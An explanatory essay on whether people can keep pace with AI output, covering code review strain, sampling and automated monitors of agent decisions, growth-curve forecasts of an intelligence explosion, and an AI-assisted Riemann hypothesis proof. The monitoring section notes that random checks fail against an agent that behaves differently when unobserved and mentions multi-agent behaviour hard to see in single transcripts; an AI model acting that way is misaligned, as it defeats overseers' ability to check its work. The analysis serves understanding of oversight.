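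The number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the company changed how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
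| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The steady rate of commenting is the closest thing in the study to a fixed human throughput. It doesn't prove that reviewers had reached their limit, since they were also producing twice as many pull requests of their own.

Careful review also became slower. After the goal was set, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Nine in ten pull requests that received a written human comment were initially finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, the equivalent time fell after its peak, but only because fewer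 went through careful review. According to the study, the company "kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster".

The available measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not unusually busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it can't show much more than that. A high merge rate means less when the reviewer is lenient or is a program, and none of these measures would detect faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

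Whether the people at this company kept pace depends on what "kept pace" means. They stopped reading all the code within ten months of the announcement, but they seem to have kept supervising it well enough to avoid an obvious decline, at least during the study.

### Sampling, filters and summaries

A manager can estimate the average quality of a large body of work by reading a random sample. A sample of 1,000 pull requests will usually give the share with errors to within about three percentage points, whether the total is a hundred thousand or ten billion. So growth in AI output does not by itself make this kind of supervision harder, and people need to read only a tiny part of what AI produces.

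But sampling measures how common errors are and prevents few of them. Someone who checks a random one per cent of changes will stop about one per cent of the bad ones. This is acceptable for spelling mistakes in a menu, but not for changes that could delete a hospital's records.

Serious errors are often rare too, which makes them hard even to detect. If a fraction *q* of items contain a serious error, a random sample of *n* items has a probability of 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ of including at least one. According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic monitor screened more than a billion decisions by the company's agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A blocked decision need not be a serious error, but suppose serious errors were equally common. Someone who read 1,000 random decisions would have a 2 per cent chance of seeing one, and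 would have to read about 141,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A billion decisions would contain around 21,000 such errors.

Anthropic's solution is to have machines read everything and pass a selection to people. Besides the monitor that can block actions in advance, a second system reviews what agents have already done. Mint reports that this system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and that about 50 of those reach a person. People can read that many in a week, so their reading speed is no longer the obstacle, and the review now depends on whether the machines select the right transcripts.

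People could check what the filter misses by sampling the decisions it let through, but a good filter leaves very few errors to find. Suppose that a billion decisions contain 1,000 serious errors and the filter catches 990. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the remaining ten, people would have to read about 260 million decisions. An easier test is to plant errors and count how many the filter catches, but this only covers the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

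Automated readers catch some things that people miss. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, all of which its engineers had missed, and found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of them. The other two-thirds or so would have got past Claude as well. The result is believable, although Anthropic sells Claude and a test on past incidents is easier to arrange than a test on future ones.

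Summaries shift the problem in a similar way. For one person to follow a single agent writing 4,500 words a minute, a summary can keep only about one word in 19. For all 30,000 agents, it can keep only about one in 567,000, and the writer of the summary, probably another AI model, selects what to include. A reader can check some summaries against the originals, but that is sampling again, with the same difficulty in catching rare omissions.

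Often people can check the outcome without reading the text. They can run a program to see whether it works, and a computer can check a formal proof that nobody has read. Where this is possible, it is probably the best way to handle the volume of AI output. Like the hospital head's method, it fails if the results take decades to show. People also have to be able to survive a bad outcome.

Some failures can't be seen in any single item. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. In the Hugging Face attack, someone who read one agent's transcript at random might have learned little about what the group was doing. Random checks would be even less likely to catch an agent that could tell when people were checking its work, because a sample represents the rest of the work only if the agent behaves the same when unobserved.

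## Deriving a year from a growth curve

To say when people will fall behind, a forecaster usually picks a quantity that is growing, measures how fast it grows, picks a threshold, and works out when the quantity will reach it. Suppose the quantity is Q₀ at time t₀ and doubles every D years. It reaches a threshold Q* at

T = t₀ + D × log₂(Q*/Q₀).

In the chapter at The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil explains exponential growth with lily pads that spread over a lake and kill its fish. If the pads cover 1/128 of the lake and double every three days, they will cover all of it after seven doublings, or 21 days. The method works well here because the fish die when the lake is covered, and the lake's size sets that threshold. "Keeping pace with AI" has no such built-in threshold, so the forecaster has to choose one and defend it.

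Under this formula, an error in the doubling time can shift the date more than an error in the threshold. Doubling the threshold delays the date by one doubling time, however high the threshold already was. If the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the whole wait is twice as long.

### Kurzweil's route to 2045

The quantity in Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that even the growth rate was rising. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He therefore fitted a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially:

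C(t) = 10^(6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11).

He bases his thresholds on an estimate of the brain's computing speed. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For the whole human race, he multiplies this by ten billion people.

| Threshold | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Year |
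|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10²¹ | 2037 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10³¹ | 2059 |

The figure in each row is 100,000 times the one above it, and the gaps between the dates shrink from 14 years to 12 to 10. The same curve therefore gives four dates spread over 36 years, none of which is 2045.

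He reached 2045 in his 2005 book by a slightly different calculation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it from the book's pages:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all living human brains.
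4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new computers will add a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil rejects the early 2030s because machines would not yet have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough. He chooses the mid-2040s instead, writing that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

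AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why a billion should be the right multiple. It might serve as an upper bound, since something disruptive should have happened by then, but that is no reason to expect the event in that year. The billion seems to come from the units. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so Kurzweil's threshold is the point at which $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains together.

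The year depends on the multiple chosen. If "early 2030s" means 2032 and growth is steady between his two dates, computing power reaches a thousand times that of all human brains in 2036, a million times in 2040 and a trillion times in 2049. His starting figures also allow some variation. According to a summary of his predictions in Computerwoche, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains by 2030. At that price, each year's new computers would already have a hundred times the computing power of all human brains.

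Kurzweil has a fair reply to part of this. He points out that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain shifts the dates by relatively few years, with a factor of 100 shifting them by about six. By the same reasoning, a critic who sets the threshold at one instead of a billion disputes only whether to expect the event in the 2030s or the 2040s.

A more important question is whether computing power is the right quantity. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of the databases were doubling every year. But he doesn't show how many years of doubling would be enough, so he can't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was. The calculation also doesn't measure what an unenhanced person can follow, which is what his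 prediction was about.

The curve also has to continue. Kurzweil knows that growth usually stops, as when rabbits in Australia ran out of food and space. He argues that each computing technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, and that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. By his count this had already happened four times, from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Those four transitions are some evidence for a fifth, but they don't help much in predicting whether it would come ten years late.

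### The "knee of the curve"

An exponential curve has no distinct point where growth takes off, which would otherwise be an obvious threshold to use. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach such a point, the "knee of the curve", at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive.

If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, its line on a chart that ends at year 10 looks flat until about year 6 and then rises steeply. On a chart that ends at year 20, the scale reaches about a million, the year 10 value is about a thousandth of that, and the bend appears at about year 16. Moving ten years along the curve has the same effect as multiplying its height by 1,024, so the curve has the same shape throughout. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by the same amount, the line is straight.

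The position of the knee in an exponential curve depends on the chart's scale, so anyone in any year can draw a chart that puts it in the present. If lily pads are spreading exponentially across a lake, there is a week when they suddenly matter to its owner, but he works out that week from the size of the lake, not from the shape of the curve.

### From METR's time horizon to a year

Many recent forecasts replace computing power with a measure of what AI can do. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. An AI agent then attempts each task six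 times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

So the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes several times faster than a person would, and it can't do every task that takes a person two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and got mixed results on the rest.

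In spring 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and 7 to reach a working year (about 2,000 hours).

The doubling time depends on which models a forecaster includes. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January, it got a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Projected from the start of April 2026, these rates give dates as much as two years apart.

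| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

All of these dates start from a doubtful number, because METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, gives a newer measurement based on much longer tasks. One contributor is Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote in his Thanksgiving letter that AI could surpass the smartest humans as early as 2027. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles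 roughly every 3.6 months.

This allows a rough check of the table. OpenAI began to release Astra in early September. Starting from 16 hours in April, doubling every 89 days gives 54 hours by then, doubling every four months gives 39, and doubling every 196 days gives 28. A working week is 40 hours, so the four-month rate fits best, although the 16-hour figure was a minimum and METR changed its tasks between April and September. Doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours would reach a working year in May 2028.

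METR's data don't show whether the doubling will last that long. METR found that steady doubling fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. METR did not fit an S-shaped curve, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and small differences in the data would put the ceiling at very different heights. That is a good reason not to predict a ceiling from these data, but it also means that the data can't rule one out.

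A working year is no better a threshold than a billion times all human brains. People work in teams, and a team of 50 works 100,000 hours in a year. Using that as the threshold makes the forecast date nearly two years later if the horizon doubles every four months. Whichever threshold a forecaster uses, a long horizon only shows that AI can do work that takes people a long time. Someone who needs a year to write a program might need only a day to test whether it works, and could still supervise machines with a horizon of a hundred years. METR's curve doesn't show when people would stop understanding or correcting AI.

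### Time horizons in real research

METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents on the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while the best models were managing week-long tasks in METR's tests.

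Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this gap undermines most forecasts from the METR curve. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure favours the agents, because he adjusts it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google estimate and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. Some of the gap is expected, because METR's professionals are new to each task, and somebody who knows the project could be up to ten times faster.

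Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working year takes 13 doublings. At four months each, that moves the date to early 2031. This is later than any date in the table, but by less than one might expect from a 33-fold gap.

Naam's stronger claim is that performance on real work is also improving more slowly, so the gap keeps widening. This is less clear from OpenAI's figures. In October its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. At 80 per cent success, Naam finds far slower growth from June to October. Both findings may be right if agents are getting better at hard tasks while remaining unreliable at easy ones. In that case the projected year depends on the required success rate as well as the threshold, and someone supervising the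 work will care most about reliability.

Models are further behind on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Growth that becomes infinite by a certain date

With a constant doubling time, a quantity gets very large but is finite at every date. A small change to the equation removes that guarantee. Let *A* be the ability of AI and suppose that

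dA/dt = kA^(1+e),

where *k* is a positive constant. If *e* is zero, the rate of growth is proportional to *A* and the doubling time never changes. If *e* is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *e* is above zero, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − ekA₀^e t)^(1/e),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(ekA₀^e).

When *e* = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the curve reaches infinity by then. With *e* = 0.1 and the same first doubling, that takes about 30 years.

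Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then. In the four-year example, the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours and the twenty-first takes a minute. Long before doublings became that short, progress would be limited by a delay that AI research can't remove, such as the time it takes to make a chip. A date at which a formula becomes infinite is therefore best read as a date by which the formula will have stopped applying, although *A* may still be enormous when it does.

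Kurzweil's curve doesn't behave this way, despite his use of the word "singularity". In his simplest model, the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers. This is the equation with *e* equal to zero, so it gives ordinary exponential growth. He gets faster growth by adding exponentially rising spending. The exponent in his printed formula grows only with the square of time, but solving his equation gives a double exponential. That is still finite at every date.

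METR also tested a hyperbolic curve, which, unlike an exponential, becomes infinite at a certain date. It fitted METR's time horizons from 2019 to early 2025 worse than an exponential did. Later estimates don't clearly favour a hyperbola either. The doubling time since 2024 is much shorter than the one since 2019, as expected if growth were hyperbolic, but the newest figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is slightly longer than the 89 days reported in January.

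### Why *e* might be above zero

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which is a reason to expect *e* to be above zero. Smarter AI doesn't speed up AI research while humans do all the work, but once AI does the research, each improvement to the AI also makes it a better researcher.

Good's argument shows that research speeds up, but not that it speeds up by more than the problems get harder, which is necessary for *e* to be above zero. Suppose that doubling the ability of AI doubles the speed of research, but each doubling requires 50 per cent more research than the last. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and if the first takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes eight years in total. If each doubling instead requires two and a half times as much research as the last, each one takes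 25 per cent longer, and there is no explosion.

Diminishing returns are common in research. After a field has made its easy discoveries, it usually needs more people and money to make the next ones at the same rate. AI research could be an exception, but anyone who expects an explosion has to argue that it is.

The other main objection is that some research requires waiting for experiments to finish. By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that AI can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If every improvement in AI requires an experiment that occupies a data centre for a month, a brilliant researcher can choose better experiments but can't finish the same one in a day. This keeps *e* low even if good ideas are plentiful, unless better ideas also make experiments unnecessary or reduce the computation they need.

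In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make an argument that is less vulnerable to both objections. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Each year, by contrast, the computation used to train the largest AI models grows about 4.5-fold, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three, and improvements made after the initial training contribute perhaps another factor of three. Altogether, they say, the cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the two are about equal, total research effort will start to grow at roughly the AI rate. They think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

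This doesn't require *e* to be above zero, because much of the growth comes from companies buying more computers. It also makes diminishing returns less of an obstacle. If the next advance needs ten times the effort, a workforce that grows by 5 per cent a year takes 47 years to supply it, and one that grows at 500 times that rate takes less than nine months. But the growth has to continue as AI approaches human ability and for some time afterwards, and companies can't multiply their spending on computers for ever.

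MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, but they concede that it is likely to be slower where experiments are expensive or take a long time, as in particle physics and drug development. By Amdahl's law, a century's work can be done in a decade only if AI can speed up at least 90 per cent of it. That seems plausible for mathematics, but much less so for medicine.

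"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also connects growth to a human limit, which Kurzweil's calculation and METR's curve don't do. It describes the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Equivalently, technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The paper concludes that human decision-making "would struggle to keep up", which is the adaptation sense of keeping pace. This claim is about institutions, which can prepare by deciding some things in advance, as the exchange did when it installed its five-second pause.

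### Evidence from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led this work under human supervision, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. If the share kept multiplying at the same rate, it would pass 100 per cent in November, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, taking February's share as 1 per cent, reaches 90 per cent around February 2027 and 99 per cent around June. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

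Claude doing a larger share of the work doesn't by itself make research faster, and Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. The best evidence of a change since then is METR's autumn investigation, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main measurement in the published report is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On this kind of index, steady exponential growth in time horizons appears as a straight line. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, so if the slope doubles, the doubling time halves.

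The central result, as quoted by The Indian Express, is that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for every source of error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. According to Infobae, METR notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

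For Good's argument, the cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. METR is confident that a faster rise in training computation wasn't responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR's staff saw far more of the internal data than any outside economist, but few people can check their reasoning because Anthropic redacted so much of it. Even the redacted material might not settle the question, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding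 up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Suppose that METR is right and Anthropic made two years of progress in one. At least three forecasts fit that fact:

- The company's pace rose once and will stay where it is. By October 2027 it will have made another two years of progress, measured at the old rate.
- The pace doubles every calendar year. By October 2027 the company will have made another four years of progress, and it will make eight the year after.
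- The pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress. The next two years' worth then takes six months, the following one three months, and progress becomes infinite in October 2027.

Only the last of these, with *e* above zero, is Good's explosion. A forecaster can't distinguish between them from a single change of pace, and the dates they imply range from next autumn to never. They would need several measurements in a row, each showing a shorter doubling time than the one before.

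Some well-informed people have moved their dates anyway. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, who now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who says that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Cotra qualifies that claim with "naively", and she also says that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the report should have surprised nobody, since the companies had been saying much the same for months.

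A related dispute concerns a threshold that Anthropic set for itself. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The company and its reviewers couldn't agree on whether the models had crossed the threshold, even though both had access to much of the same data about the past.

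The runaway dates depend most on whether anything will slow the research. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It says its view changed several times during the investigation and that it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

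## The argument that AI's results will exceed human understanding

Unlike a growth curve, Harari's prediction that people will be "the cows of the future" is directly about human understanding, mostly of finance. In steps, it runs:

1. AI will build a financial system too complex for any human to understand.
2. People will depend on that system for their jobs and savings.
3. People can't control a system that none of them understands.
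4. Therefore people will live under AI's financial system as cows live under ours.

The first premise is a forecast, and a believable one if AI keeps improving. The second is nearly true already, since most people depend on banks whose workings they don't understand. Harari supports the third mainly by comparing people with cows, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. A cow doesn't understand futures contracts, but she would still be confined if she did, because she can't ask the farmer to explain himself, hire an auditor or vote to close the exchange. People can do all of these things even when they don't understand the system.

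Harari could answer that these powers may become useless. The explanations might be incomprehensible, the auditors might rely on AI themselves, and closing the system might ruin everyone. Any of these could happen, but each is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Some evidence comes from mathematics, where AI helped produce a proof in late 2026 that apparently nobody understood for a time.

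### A proof its author didn't fully understand

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and a standard method extends it to almost all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be, and mathematicians can estimate quite precisely how many there are below any given number.

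On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician whose claim prompted Wang's warning, posted a four-page note announcing a proof. According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, choosing the direction while the model did much of the technical work. He released a formal proof in the programming language Lean instead of a paper. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts its size at 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Only one file contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

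Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted he is not yet expert in the parts of the claimed proof that Claude worked out. He based his own account of those parts on a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense". The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

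Mathematicians had struggled to check each other's work long before this. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked specialists in formal proof to check one of his results by computer, because nobody else knew the field well enough to do it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that the check took half a year and found the proof correct. But Scholze had written the argument himself and could answer questions about it, whereas no human author could explain every part of the Riemann proof.

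### What the computer checked and what people had to check

A formal proof spells out every step, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each one against the rules of logic and the definitions in the file. The kernel is conventional software that follows its instructions literally and has little in common with an AI model, though Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that having one computer check another's work sounds circular. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in the others.

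The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, announced their "full confidence" in the proof. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), uses four criteria:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
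4. Every step of the proof is valid.

Computers can settle the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent programs compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers went through the steps. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check on his university's servers, using a second kernel to go through the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. It found no errors. He also confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because anyone can prove anything in Lean by adding a false axiom. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that a user can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on, so a checker has to make sure that no such gaps remain.

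Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is right about the steps of the proof, but people still had to check that the statement at the top of the Lean file is the famous problem, because Lean can confirm only that the argument proves that statement.

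An error in a formal statement is easy to miss. Suppose a file proves that every even prime number greater than two is a multiple of seven. Lean will accept the proof because no such primes exist, so there are no exceptions. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns that a formalization can compile even if it depends on an impossible condition like this one or proves something weaker than intended. As a precaution, the study had one AI model translate each Lean statement back into literal English, errors included, and another compare the translation with the original. This helps, but it means relying partly on AI models again instead of on Lean.

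On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and said that results without formal proofs could contain errors. CzechCrunch reports that people have since found flaws in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs too, either because the statement didn't match the intended problem or because the proof relied on non-standard assumptions.

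The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its formal statement is about a line long, Mathlib already contained it, and experts in number theory had vetted it. People had to understand only that statement and the definition of the zeta function to gain confidence in 17 million lines. If an AI system proved a theorem about hundreds of concepts that it had defined itself, people would have to understand all those definitions to know what it had proved. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) calls this problem the semantic gap. The paper also says that recent formal proofs are too large for any one person to read and check, and that doing so would take a substantial collective effort.

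### From four years of reading to a week

In his announcement, Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. At 500 words a page and the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading it once would take about 8,750 hours, or more than four years of full-time reading. This looks like good evidence that people can't keep pace with AI in the sense of understanding its results.

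But the page count was a joke. According to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said so on 23 November and apologised for the confusion. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him explaining that he finds large numbers extremely funny. He also said the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

The 17 million lines of code were a poor guide to the difficulty of the proof. Volunteers who analysed the code found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of it, ITHome reports. The rest built the tools for that argument, including established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Deleting everything that the main theorems didn't use removed only about 8 per cent of the code, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

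On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Working with colleagues and Claude, he expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that the division into files had hidden, and then condensed the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, and the researchers suggested directions.

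| Date in 2026 | Version | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Original Lean proof | About 17 million lines | Passed machine checks the next day |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 265 pages | Relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove |
| 25 November | Readable Lean edition | About 300,000 lines | Passed machine checks |
| 25 November | Compact Lean edition | About 76,000 lines | Passed machine checks |
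| By end of November | Two detailed expositions | 1,687 and 1,155 pages | No complete independent review by people |

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says that AI did a significant part of the work on the two expositions. At the speed used above, someone could read the shorter one in a 40-hour working week. Nobody reads research mathematics that fast, but a specialist who needed an hour for each page would still finish in about seven months.

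Mathematicians sometimes wait that long to understand human work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, they learned of a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. The draft is about 900 pages long. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it.

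### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

The sum of the first few odd numbers is always a square, as in 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A computer can check a formal proof of this in an instant. A drawing can show why it is true. Adding an L-shaped border along two sides of a square of dots makes a slightly larger square, and each new border contains the next odd number of dots. Someone who has only heard that the proof passed knows that the result is true but not why.

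Mathematicians knew within a day, from machine checks, that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct. Their understanding of why it works has come more slowly, and in pieces. Rubinstein's guide explains the basic argument in 15 steps, Root.cz reports. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. Whole numbers illustrate why this is useful. A positive whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ must be at least 2¹⁰⁰, so a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ and between zero and 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 can only be zero. The proof uses far more complicated objects, but a reader can understand part of why it works without reading any Lean code.

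In early December, mathematicians seem to have understood the outline of the announced proof much better than its core. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into 14 components. It locates the difficulty in one estimate about prime numbers and describes the steps from there to the Riemann hypothesis as well understood. Rubinstein's guide reduces a similar estimate to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out the key arithmetic bound.

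A team in Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević says it has gone further and written out the entire proof in ordinary mathematical language, with a clearer logical structure. srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that the work took only a few days and relied heavily on AI. If specialists confirm the account, AI will have both caused the period in which nobody understood the proof and shortened it. Mathematicians still have to read and understand a readable text, however, and ITHome noted that none had yet read Sernau's version all the way through.

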